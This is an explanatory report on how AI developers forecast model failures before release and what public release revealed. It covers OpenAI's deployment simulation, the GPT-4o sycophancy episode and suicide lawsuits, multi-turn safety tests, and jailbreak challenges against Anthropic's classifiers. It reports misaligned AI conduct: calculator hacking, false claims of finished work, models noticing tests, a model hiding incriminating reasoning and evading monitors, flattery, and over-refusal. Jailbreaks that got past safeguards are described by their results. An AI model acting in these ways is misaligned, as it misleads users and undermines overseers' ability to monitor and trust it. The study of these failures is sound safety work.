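For GPT-5.4, the researchers searched about 700,000 real conversations for further new misconduct and found none. They had decided beforehand how to interpret such a result. A fault that turns up 20 times on average in a sample of that size has about a 0.5% chance of turning up fewer than ten times. Allowing for as many as ten different new faults, they could be 95% confident that none occurred in more than about 3 of every 100,000 replies. This bound assumes that the audit detects every fault that appears ten or more times, and calculator hacking is the only real test of that assumption. The search also covered only misaligned conduct,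 so it could miss a new way of upsetting or misleading people.

Calculator hacking then became the method's worst failure. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the true rate was 21 times that. A developer who trusted the forecast would have thought the fault had nearly disappeared, when it had become three times as common as in GPT-5.2. The researchers blame most of the error on the simulator. Calculator hacking consists of misusing a browser, so it may well be sensitive to how the simulator handles the browser. The researchers concede that errors this large limit how much anyone can rely on the current method.

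### Whether the model can tell

A replayed conversation should look like any other request to the model, and the researchers checked this with GPT-5.2. They took transcripts from real use, simulation and six groups of conventional tests, including coding tasks, mathematics problems and scenarios designed to elicit scheming. A separate run of GPT-5.2 then classified whether each transcript came from a test. It labelled 98.9–100% of the transcripts in each conventional group as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. OpenAI reports 5.1% for simulated ones.

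The clues in the conventional tests were mostly crude, such as exam-style questions or a demand for a file called "solution.py". Most of the real conversations that the model mistook for tests came from people trying out its abilities or asking for help with school assignments, which resemble tests.

A model may be able to spot a test without using that knowledge, so the researchers also searched the model's written reasoning for explicit remarks that someone was testing its alignment, and for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how people oversee or grade it.

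| Measure | Conventional tests | Real use |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised as a test when asked | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% of alignment tests | 0.018% |
| Metagaming | 0.84–76% | 0.12% |

On all three measures, the simulation was within a factor of 2.6 of real use. Automated monitors also judged that such thoughts affected the model's decisions more often in the alignment tests than in the simulation. A good result in an alignment test may therefore partly reflect a model behaving better than usual, and a replayed conversation gives it much less reason to do so.

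Replayed conversations can still contain clues that they are tests. On a forum where Williams and colleagues presented the work, a reader asked which simulated situations made a model mention that it might be in a test. A reply pointed to tool errors and other surprises, such as a file that had changed since the model last read it, though these happen in real use too. The replayed conversation also contains an older model's answers, which a newer model might recognise as not its own. The measurements are for GPT-5.2 and don't show whether later models would notice replays more often.

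### Agents and pretend tools

Replaying a chat is fairly easy because the reply is only text. Replaying an agent's session is harder because the agent may edit files, query a database or send messages, and a single session can involve hundreds of such actions. If an unreleased agent replays a session with real tools, it could leak information or damage something during the test. Without tools, its behaviour is not realistic.

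Williams and colleagues used another language model to play the part of the tools. Whenever the agent issues a command, this model makes up a plausible result. They tried it on the roughly 120,000 sessions of OpenAI staff using Codex, and found that it did much better with four kinds of help:

- the original session, so that an identical command gets the identical result, including any temporary breakdown;
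- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, on which it can run commands that need nothing outside;
- a collection of past commands and their results from other sessions;
- read-only access to network services.

To measure the realism, they showed GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated ending to the same session and asked it to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one only 11.6% of the time without the extra help, and 49.5% of the time with all four aids, about what guessing would produce. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions, it also misbehaved at rates close to those in the real ones. The researchers then replayed the sessions with GPT-5.5 before its release, and it misbehaved more than GPT-5.4 in most categories.

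A GPT-5.4 model also simulated the tools, and the researchers had improved both the imitation and the judge over eight rounds. A different or stronger judge might still detect the imitation. The staff sessions came from a subset for which OpenAI had a complete record of the code, and outside customers' setups are messier.

*Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank tests customer-service agents on simulated conversations before customers use them. A batch of 100 conversations takes less than ten minutes, and the tests have caught failed tool calls and a faulty server set-up. Tools that only look things up may stay live, but Nubank replaces any tool that changes something with a stand-in that returns a suitable answer. A stand-in can show that an agent tried to delete the wrong file, but not what would have happened next. Nubank's engineers acknowledge that delays,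 lasting changes and side effects remain untested, and they still compare agents on real customers before deciding between them.

### Doing it without the company's data

OpenAI can't share its users' conversations with outsiders, so Williams and colleagues tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations. Its creators gave people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024 in return for permission to publish the transcripts. The team had each of three GPT-5-series models write the final reply in 100,000 of the conversations.

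The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They correctly predicted which of two models would show more of a given fault 63.9% of the time. That is surprisingly good for conversations two or three years out of date, but a weak basis for deciding on a launch.

Two of the same researchers give more detail in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026). About two thirds of the conversations they sampled had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. Prediction errors were about 37 times as large for the six faults closely tied to agents and tools, including calculator hacking and false claims of finished work, as for the others. The collection is therefore useful for ordinary chat but nearly useless for the work that companies now sell agents to do, a difference that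 the average error obscures. Even so, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on these old conversations about as often as it had in live use.

Outsiders usually can't read a model's full reasoning either. Hiding the reasoning from the grader made the forecasts only slightly worse on average, but it roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty, which is to be expected, since such uncertainty is hard to spot without reading the reasoning.

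Sheahan and Carroll also compared 15 models from four companies on 10,000 of the public conversations, with an OpenAI model as judge. Eleven of the models also appear in a ranking from Petri, an Anthropic auditing tool that generates high-stakes scenarios, and the two rankings agreed almost perfectly. This may be because both mostly measure general quality, in which case their agreement is little evidence that everyday faults predict serious ones. The researchers admit that their judge might favour OpenAI's models. Replacing it barely changed the ranking, but the replacement was also an OpenAI model.

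### Faults too rare to replay

OpenAI does not expect its simulation to measure faults that happen in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. The extrapolation method of Jones and colleagues looks more promising for those, because it relies on a trend among the riskiest requests and works even if the fault never appears in the test.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the riskiest request in 100 brings out the behaviour once in a million tries, and the riskiest in 1,000 does so once in 10,000 tries. The method looks at −ln p, where p is the probability of the behaviour on each try. This value falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2, when the number of requests grows tenfold. If each further tenfold increase reduces it by another third, it reaches 6.1 for the riskiest request in 10,000, 4.1 for the riskiest in 100,000 and 2.7 for the riskiest in a million. These values convert to the following probabilities.

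| Number of requests | Chance that the riskiest one brings out the behaviour |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | About 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | About 1 in 60 |
| 1 million | About 1 in 15 |

A test of 1,000 requests would almost certainly show no problem, yet the forecast for a million is alarming. Danger can also build up across many requests that are each only slightly risky. If 100,000 requests each have a one in 100,000 chance of producing dangerous instructions, the chance that at least one does so is about 63%. Jones and colleagues found this in their tests, where the total risk could be high although no single request was very likely to succeed.

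The researchers tested the method on dangerous chemistry and also on misconduct that involves no attacker. They had a model write 100,000 sets of standing instructions, like those a business uses to turn a general model into a sales or medical assistant, and asked the resulting assistants questions with two possible answers. One answer showed a desire for power, a wish to avoid being switched off or an attempt to copy the model elsewhere. The method's forecast of how likely the worst assistant was to choose that answer was off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for a simpler statistical method. The researchers warn that a model's choice between two written answers may not reflect what it does when it can act freely.

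The two companies' methods miss different faults. Deployment simulation can find a fault that nobody thought of if it is fairly common, while extrapolation can predict much rarer faults, but only those that somebody has thought to measure. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing the test requests for extrapolation from past use, and continuing to measure the riskiest requests after release to give warning of how much longer a model can run at low risk.

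Williams and colleagues suggest another way to find rare faults, by replaying a larger share of risky conversations and correcting for this afterwards. If a fault can happen in just one conversation in 1,000, a developer that replays only those conversations will see it 1,000 times as often, and can divide the measured rate by 1,000 to estimate the rate across all conversations. But the developer again needs a good idea of which conversations are risky.

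### What the method still needs from users

Deployment simulation needs conversations from an earlier release. OpenAI tested GPT-5.4 by replaying conversations that hundreds of thousands of people had already had with GPT-5.2, an imperfect model. A company launching its first chatbot or a new kind of product has nothing to replay. The method therefore partly supports iterative deployment, since each release supplies conversations for testing the next. It also weakens the case for discovering common faults in public, because a developer with a few hundred thousand suitable conversations can now look for many of them privately.

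The conversations come only from ChatGPT users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and those users may differ from the rest. If many of them withdrew permission, or if those with the most sensitive problems did, the sample would become less representative with no visible error in the results.

Old conversations also can't contain requests that people make only once a model is good enough to answer them. The three forecasts covered successive models in one series, sold for similar purposes, and the researchers warn against expecting the same accuracy after a large increase in a model's abilities. A new tool, a news event or the start of a school term can also change what people ask.

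Another weakness is that the same automated graders score both the forecast and the outcome. If a grader misses a certain kind of lie, it will miss it both before and after release, and the two rates will still match. The researchers had validated the graders for earlier work, but a close match shows only that the simulation predicts what the graders will find.

Many of the graders rely on the model's written reasoning, which is also becoming less dependable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation with more than 54,000 of its staff's coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misconduct as GPT-5.6 Sol. But the card also reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its written reasoning and can sometimes evade monitors when testers tell it to. Some of the drop in flags could therefore come from misconduct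 that has become harder to see, although OpenAI has other evidence that Astra behaves better, including tests of its actions. Tomek Korbak, one of the leading contributors to the simulation study, said he was "deeply worried" that the reasoning was becoming less dependable, Transformer reported. He said that monitoring a model's reasoning had no good substitute at present.

OpenAI developed the method, ran the study and owns the data, and nobody else can repeat the decisive comparison with live use. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* described the results and their limits but had no outside test to report. *GPT 5.5*, thezvi's review of that model's safety document, also had to rely on OpenAI's published rates.

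OpenAI has since used the method for real launches. In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), the simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce forbidden content about as often as GPT-5.5 overall. It predicted that sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies and that bad replies about mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI judged that these differences did not materially change the risk and released the model. It also reported that the simulator now reproduced GPT-5.5's live rates with a median error of a factor of 1.2.

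That figure shows how well the simulator works on a model already in use, which is easier than forecasting a new one. OpenAI published forecasts for GPT-5.5 before the model's release and warned that changes in traffic and in its own processing made them imperfect. By July it had altered the simulation so much that it could no longer fairly compare those forecasts with what happened. It promised to prioritise such comparisons for future models.

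## Flattery and emotional dependence, which short tests approved

Deployment simulation regenerates one reply at a time, so it can't show how flattery or growing attachment affects a user over months. OpenAI ran into two such problems in 2025. One update flattered people so crudely that the public noticed within days. The other problem, safeguards that weakened over long conversations, was harder to notice, and OpenAI acknowledged it only after people had been using GPT-4o for 15 months.

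### The update of April 2025

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter or agree with its user at the expense of honesty. The problem was familiar by 2025. The programmer Simon Willison, in *7 posts tagged “sycophancy”*, quotes the researcher Sam Bowman, who thought in April 2023 that more capable models might be more prone to it. OpenAI discouraged it in the published rules for its models, and its staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time.

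OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in the model's first year. An update often combined many small changes that engineers had first tested separately. The April changes were meant to make better use of user feedback, fresher data and memory, which lets the chatbot draw on a person's earlier conversations. Each change looked like an improvement by itself.

The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thinks probably made the model more flattering. During this stage of training, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them for qualities such as correctness and safety, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A small change in a signal's weight can reverse which answer scores higher. In an invented example, an honest answer scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0.6 on user approval, while a flattering one scores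 0.7 and 0.95. If approval has a weight of 0.8, the honest answer has the higher total, 1.48 to 1.46. At a weight of 0.9, the flattering answer does, 1.555 to 1.54. OpenAI's early assessment was that its changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, quotes a suggestion by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, that sycophancy probably results when the person who asks the question also rates the answer. Users rated answers to their own questions in both the thumbs-up data and the A/B test. Because the update flattered the same users who judged it, the test was very unlikely to catch a fault caused by giving too much weight to their approval.

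The results of OpenAI's automated tests, including those of the model's behaviour, generally looked as good as those of the A/B test. The uneasy testers were more concerned about the model's tone and style, and did not explicitly mention sycophancy. None of the tests used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. Researchers at the company were studying emotional reliance and the way a model mirrors its user, but the launch procedure did not yet include their work.

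The company then had to decide whether to hold back an update because a few people were uneasy about it, even though all the measurements were favourable. It released the update, and a week later called that decision "the wrong call".

OpenAI completed the rollout on Friday, April 25, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and began the rollback on Monday. By then users had made the fault widely known. Willison's favourite example came from Reddit, where the chatbot had called a user's plan to sell excrement on a stick genius and encouraged them to put $30,000 into it. Jokes like this were easy to repeat and post, so thousands of people could compare results. Users in the A/B test had met the same flattery, but each saw only their own conversations, probably without knowing that the version was new, and the company looked at averages. Full release brought publicity as well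 as more users. A developer might get much of the same benefit from a few hundred volunteers who know they are trying a new version and can talk to one another.

Someone also extracted the model's standing instructions before and after Sunday's repair, and Willison compared the two versions. The old version told the model to match the user's "vibe", while the new one told it to be warm but honest and to avoid flattery. Willison first thought the old wording had caused the flattery, but OpenAI later confirmed that it hadn't. The new instructions were a temporary measure while the company restored the earlier model.

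### What the testers' unease was worth

Willison thought the biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B results over the people who had tried the model, though that is easier to say in hindsight. Lambert points out that new models often seem odd in ways that are hard to describe, and that researchers learn to trust what they can measure. He estimates that OpenAI was looking at perhaps hundreds of measurements, nearly all encouraging.

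How much weight to give a tester's unease depends on how often it is a false alarm. Suppose that 5 of every 100 updates have a serious fault, and that testers feel uneasy about 90% of the faulty ones and 20% of the sound ones. They will then feel uneasy about 4.5 faulty updates and 19 sound ones, so a company that cancelled an update at every alarm would cancel about four sound ones for each faulty one. It could instead spend another day finding out what was bothering the testers. In April 2025, a few dozen questions inviting the model to praise bad ideas would probably have been enough to find out.

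Public release was therefore a fast but unnecessary way to find this fault. OpenAI knew about sycophancy, had a written rule against it and had staff who sensed that something had changed. In the earlier calculation, t, the chance that further testing would have found the fault, was high, and a short delay would have done little harm. The harm done in the meantime is unknown. OpenAI wrote that the update had validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, raising concerns about mental health, but it did not estimate how many people were affected.

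The company promised to treat behavioural problems such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality as grounds for stopping a launch, even if the only evidence was a tester's judgement and the A/B test looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy and to announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations. It had not announced this one because it had expected the change to be small.

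Some people in the field suspected that OpenAI had made the model flattering on purpose to keep users coming back, and withdrew it only because users complained. Lambert disagrees. He thinks OpenAI's training grew more complicated faster than its tests improved. He also thinks people at leading laboratories often use customised versions of their models, which makes it harder for them to see what an ordinary user sees.

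### Safeguards that weaken in long conversations

The second problem had started earlier and was much harder to see. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and soon told it about his suicidal thoughts, according to Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*. He died in April 2025. On August 26, his parents sued OpenAI and Altman for wrongful death, negligence and selling a defective product, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). The family's lawyer says that over months of long conversations, the chatbot answered Adam's questions about suicide methods and offered to help him write a farewell letter.

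OpenAI published a post about people in crisis on the day the suit was filed. News' *ChatGPT accused in the suicide of a young man* (2025) reported that in the same month the company acknowledged that its models' safety training can weaken over a long exchange. The model may direct someone to a helpline when they first mention suicide, but many messages later give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

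In its answer to the court in November, OpenAI attributed the death to the boy's "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT, among other causes. It said he had broken terms that forbid asking for advice on self-harm, had had suicidal thoughts since he was 11, and had been ignored when he told people around him. The logs are sealed, so outsiders can't check either side's account. But OpenAI had foreseen that users would bring up suicide, and by May 2025 it was testing its models' answers to questions about it before each release. The tests it described did not cover how those answers might change over months of conversation.

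That a user broke a rule about self-harm is also a weak defence for a product that people in distress are likely to use. Several families argue that OpenAI could have built a firmer barrier because it had built one for copyright. According to Bloomberg Government, the Raines allege in their complaint that the company blocked requests for copyrighted material but chose not to block conversations about self-harm. The parents of Bowen Wan, a woman with epilepsy who died in February 2026 after allegedly following ChatGPT's advice to stop her medication, make a similar argument, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. The copyright comparison shows that a limit was technically possible, though simply blocking the conversation would often be the wrong response to a person in crisis, who may need it to continue until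 help arrives.

### The first estimates

In October 2025, when OpenAI had about 800 million weekly users, it published estimates of how many of them showed certain signs of distress or attachment in a given week.

| Sign in a given week | Share of users | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
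| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The company cautioned that such conversations are rare and hard to detect, so the figures are rough. The figures also don't show how many people the chatbot made worse, since many would have been ill or suicidal without it and some may have found it helpful.

The shares are tiny, which helps explain why ordinary measurements missed the problem. If every user with signs of psychosis switched from approving of the chatbot to disapproving, the overall approval rate would fall by only 0.07 percentage points. That drop could easily be mistaken for noise in an A/B test. In practice the rate might even rise, since users may be pleased with a chatbot that confirms their delusions.

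OpenAI also tested its models on difficult conversations it had selected. Its updated GPT-5 responded as the company wanted in 97% of those about emotional reliance, compared with 50% for the version launched in August. OpenAI designed and graded the test itself, which makes the improvement less certain. The earlier version's low score matters more, because the company could have run such a test before the launch.

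### The lawsuits

Seven more suits followed Raine on November 6, 2025, on behalf of six adults and a 17-year-old, four of whom had died by suicide. Fortune (2025) reported the plaintiffs' claim that OpenAI had released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative". If the courts confirm that, people at OpenAI knew about the fault before release, and this example would be much weaker evidence that release reveals what testing misses.

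At the end of January 2026, a San Francisco judge brought 13 cases together, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). By July there were about two dozen, and the families' lawyers expected at least 50, according to Swift's report from a hearing, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026). Microsoft is also a defendant. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead the families' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). There were 33 coordinated suits on December 1, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The litigation could last for years.

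One of the cases concerns a victim who was not the ChatGPT user. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and himself in August 2025. Her estate claims in state court that ChatGPT had confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reported that Soelberg's own estate sued separately in federal court and that Judge Richard Seeborg allowed both suits to continue in April 2026. Adams took no part in the conversations, so OpenAI could hardly argue that she had broken its terms of use.

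Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI, each separately, on October 14, 2026. Many of their claims resemble those that states had recently settled with Meta over teenagers' use of social media. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports five private complaints in the same period. Florida had already filed its own suit.

As of December 2026, the courts had not decided whether OpenAI is legally responsible for the deaths, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, a report on Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. The cases may show what the company knew and when, but they are a poor measure of how common the harm is, because they include only families who discover the conversations and find a lawyer.

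OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024. It acknowledged the weakness in long conversations 15 months after the launch and published its estimates two months later. In August 2025 it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, but restored the older model for paying customers after people who had grown fond of it protested. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from the consumer app on February 13, 2026, the day after Bowen Wan died. It had rolled back the April update in about a day, but by August some users were attached to the model itself and withdrawing it was a loss to them.

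### Tests that last longer than one message

Developers can look for failing safeguards without waiting for users to encounter them. One AI model plays a person in distress, another answers, and a grader judges the replies. In such tests, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.1, which it had already released, responded appropriately in 56% of conversations about suicide and self-harm. Two later models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, did so in 78% and 86%. The company also gave its models real conversations that had already become worrying, to see whether the models could change course.

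The later Claude Opus 4.6 scored 99.7% on single messages about self-harm but 82% on conversations of several turns. Part of the gap arises because a longer conversation gives the model more chances to fail. But a constant risk of 0.3% per reply would take about 66 replies to add up to 18%, and the test conversations were much shorter. The longer scenarios may also be harder, or the model may get worse as a conversation goes on.

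Testers can't easily distinguish a constant risk from a growing one in a short test. The table compares a constant risk of 0.3% per reply with an invented risk that starts at 0.3% and rises by 0.03 percentage points with each reply.

| Replies in the conversation | At least one bad reply, constant risk | At least one bad reply, growing risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 3% | 4% |
| 50 | 14% | 41% |
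| 200 | 45% | 99.9% |

In 300 test conversations of ten replies each, a developer would expect about 9 failures if the risk per reply stays constant and 13 if it grows during the conversation, a difference that chance could easily produce. With 50 replies each, the expected numbers are 42 and 122.

*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) reports that the share of safe replies fell as conversations lengthened. Because the simulated attacker might have become more skilful along the way, the researchers measured the pressure it applied separately, and concluded that its prompts had not become more dangerous or effective. This suggests that the model's own reliability declined. However, the simulated users were trying to obtain harmful answers, which a lonely teenager usually isn't doing.

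Other testers have tried to make the simulated person more like a real one. The company Mpathic had 50 clinicians design 300 role plays, each 10 to 15 turns long, and tested six leading models on suicide and eating disorders. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reported that the models generally handled an explicit risk of suicide better than indirect signs. According to the testing company Vals AI, tests by the family media nonprofit Common Sense Media found that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI did better on single, explicit prompts than in longer conversations with simulated teenagers. Axios' *Study* (2026) reported that Transluce, a research organisation, improved its simulated users with patterns that OpenAI and Anthropic had drawn from real chats. The companies shared anonymised patterns but kept the conversations private, a promising compromise because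 it lets outsiders run realistic tests without reading private messages.

Anthropic recommended multi-turn testing to the industry in a research post of November 13, 2026. In its method, an AI model plays the user and responds to what the tested model has just written, so each run can develop differently. The tested model fails if any of its replies is inappropriate, according to Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. In one example, a user disguises a romance scam, step by step, as helping a recently widowed relative find a partner. Each question seems harmless, but together they reveal a plan to exploit vulnerable people.

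The post also discusses what counts as a good answer. A model that refuses every question about suicide would do well on a test of refusals but fail a person who needs help. Anthropic called this a failure in itself, in a passage Ryan quotes in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. It wanted psychologists and other specialists to help define good answers, and human experts to check the automated graders, which may pass an otherwise harmful reply because it includes a warning.

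Such tests would probably have revealed the weakness that OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025, since a developer can easily run thousands of conversations of several hundred messages. They are less useful for detecting emotional dependence. Anthropic's post warns that a model may answer the first message well and the fifth badly, whereas dependence can develop over hundreds of conversations in which no single reply is inappropriate. Simulated users also can't show whether a model leads people to neglect friends or lose sleep.

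### Looking for flattery in real conversations

Another way to find sycophancy is to search past conversations. Anthropic did this in 2026 for conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. An automatic classifier checked whether Claude was willing to push back, held its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly. According to results quoted by Willison, Claude was sycophantic in 9% of the conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

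The overall figure would have hidden the problem, as OpenAI's averages did. In these two subjects the user often wants agreement and there may be no fact to settle the question, so a model can easily give way. Splitting results by subject takes little effort, and a developer could do the same with the conversations from an A/B test before widening the release. However, the classifier is Anthropic's own, and it rates Claude's words, so it can't show whether someone left a partner or stopped seeing a doctor as a result. A study of live conversations also finds flattery only after people have received it.

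### Whether volunteers could have found it

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had already run a randomised trial of ChatGPT's emotional effects and published the results in March 2025, a month before the sycophantic update. In the trial, 981 consenting participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers assigned them at random to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

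The randomised comparisons gave mixed results. Voice seemed to do better than text at first, but the advantage faded among heavy users. People assigned personal conversations were slightly lonelier but less dependent on the chatbot than those assigned open-ended ones. The clearest pattern was that people who used the chatbot more each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and spent less time with others. However, participants chose how much to use it beyond the minimum, so loneliness may have led people to use it more. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so the trial couldn't show how they would have fared without it.

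The trial was large enough to detect modest changes in a questionnaire score but far too small for the gravest harms. At the weekly rates that OpenAI later estimated, about 1.5 people in a group of 981 would show signs of suicidal planning and 0.7 would show signs of psychosis or mania. The number of people needed in each of two groups, for an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level, is roughly

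n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the rates in the two groups.

| Outcome | Effect to detect | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| Score on a dependence questionnaire | Shift of a fifth of a standard deviation | About 390 |
| Signs of suicidal planning in one week | Doubling from 0.15% | About 16,000 |
| Signs of psychosis or mania in one week | Doubling from 0.07% | About 34,000 |

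The first row comes from the corresponding formula for averages. Following the same people for many weeks would gather more cases and reduce the numbers in the other two rows. A company of OpenAI's size could probably recruit even 68,000 volunteers, because they would be about 0.006% of ChatGPT's users in December 2026.

A harder problem is enrolling the people most at risk. An ethics committee would probably exclude people at high risk of suicide, or require close supervision that changes how they use the chatbot. Adam Raine was a minor, so his parents would have had to consent, and they would then have known about his conversations. Participants would be better protected than users in an ordinary launch, but the same safeguards would lead the trial to understate the harm to people who use the chatbot unsupervised.

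Frequent updates also make long trials difficult. GPT-4o received a major update about every two or three months in its first year, so a six-month trial of one version would end after OpenAI had replaced it twice. A trial could instead compare features that last longer than a version, such as memory or an affectionate manner. Memory is a good candidate because OpenAI found that it sometimes made sycophancy worse. A developer could also recruit volunteers, keep one group on the old version for six months while another gets the new one, and survey both regularly.

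A trial with consenting volunteers could therefore have easily found the flattery of April 2025, although a simple test would have been quicker. It could probably also have detected growing dependence on GPT-4o if it had lasted for months and included people who used the chatbot for hours a day. It probably would not have shown that the model contributed to a suicide or a psychotic episode. For harms that rare, the developer would have to treat a rise in dependence, or a failure in a long simulated conversation, as enough reason to change the model. OpenAI had data on dependence a month before the April update, but its launch procedure did not yet consider such research.

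## Jailbreaks found after release: the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

A jailbreak is a way past a model's safeguards, and people usually find one by looking for it. A narrow jailbreak works for a single task or kind of request, while a universal one works for a whole class of harmful requests. Developers can pay people to look for jailbreaks before release, and many more people will look afterwards for their own reasons. Anthropic has a record of searches both before and after release.

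### An open week in February 2025

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a pair of safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen what users ask and what the model answers. Anthropic wrote a list of principles defining allowed and forbidden content, which permits recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. Claude then generated many examples of both kinds of content, and Anthropic trained the classifiers on them.

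Anthropic first invited independent testers to attack a prototype. It gave them ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, and offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that drew detailed answers to all ten. Over two months, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and none succeeded. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and used a lot of computing power, so Anthropic revised it. In a test with 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts, 86% succeeded against the unprotected model and 4.4% against the model with the revised classifiers. The classifiers raised refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38%, a difference that chance could explain, and increased computing use by about 24%.

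From February 3 to 10, 2025, Anthropic put the revised system online and let anyone attack it, this time with eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants together spent about 3,700 hours and exchanged more than 300,000 messages with it. Nobody got it to answer all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak and another with one that Anthropic considered borderline. HackerOne, the platform that hosted the challenge, puts the prizes at $55,000 in *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*.

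The open week resembled a release because Anthropic did not choose the attackers. But unlike in a real launch, everyone involved had volunteered, and a successful attack harmed nobody else.

The earlier testers could easily have missed a universal jailbreak by chance, even if the system they attacked was as weak as the one the public attacked. If attackers find a universal jailbreak once in 3,700 hours on average, the chance that they find none in h hours is about e^(−h/3,700), which is 44% for 3,000 hours. For a 95% chance of finding one, a developer would need about 11,000 hours of attacks, or roughly 1,000 people who each spent as long on it as the average participant in the open week.

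This calculation is crude, since a single success gives a very uncertain rate and the two groups attacked different versions. The open week was also easier in some ways than attacking a real service. An automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer counted, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged, whereas a company could normally repair them and investigate people who repeatedly triggered them. The hours were not equally productive either. All four successes came at the end, perhaps because attackers needed several days to learn the system, or because the cash prizes Anthropic announced on the third day drew in better attackers. If learning matters, a few people working for a month may find more jailbreaks than many people working for a day.

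### What testers had found by June 2026

By 2026 a jailbreak could do more damage. In April, Anthropic had restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners because of its hacking ability, and hoped to make such abilities available to everyone once its safeguards were strong enough. On June 9 it released a new model in two forms, described in its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Mythos 5, which had the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, went to the partners in Project Glasswing, the company's programme for organisations that defend important software. Fable 5, the same model with the safeguards in place, went on general sale.

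When Fable 5's classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user sees a notice. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* describes two stages of screening for hacking. The first checks the model's internal activity for signs of misuse, and a second classifier determines how to handle anything the first flags. Anthropic also began keeping business customers' data for 30 days to look for attacks spread across many requests.

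SC Media also reports the results of the tests before launch.

| Tester | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's automated attackers | Up to 400 turns per attempt | 5.4% succeeded, mostly on simple tasks, against 56.6% for Opus 4.8 |
| Public bug bounty | About 100,000 attempts in 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak, two narrow ones |
| Private bug bounty | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
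| 10a Labs | 20 hours | No ransomware |
| Trajectory Labs | Five days | Exploited a flaw in the Firefox browser |
| UK AI Security Institute | About two days | Partial jailbreak |

10a Labs and Trajectory Labs attacked Fable 5's safeguards as applied to the weaker Opus 4.8, and Anthropic says Trajectory Labs got past an early version of them. The UK institute's result is more worrying because the institute tested the final launch version. Within a few hours it got past the safeguards for single requests about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two days it could make the model take several malicious steps with software tools, though it never completed a long attack. The institute warned that these were interim results from a short test, and that the time taken was not a measure of how robust the safeguards were.

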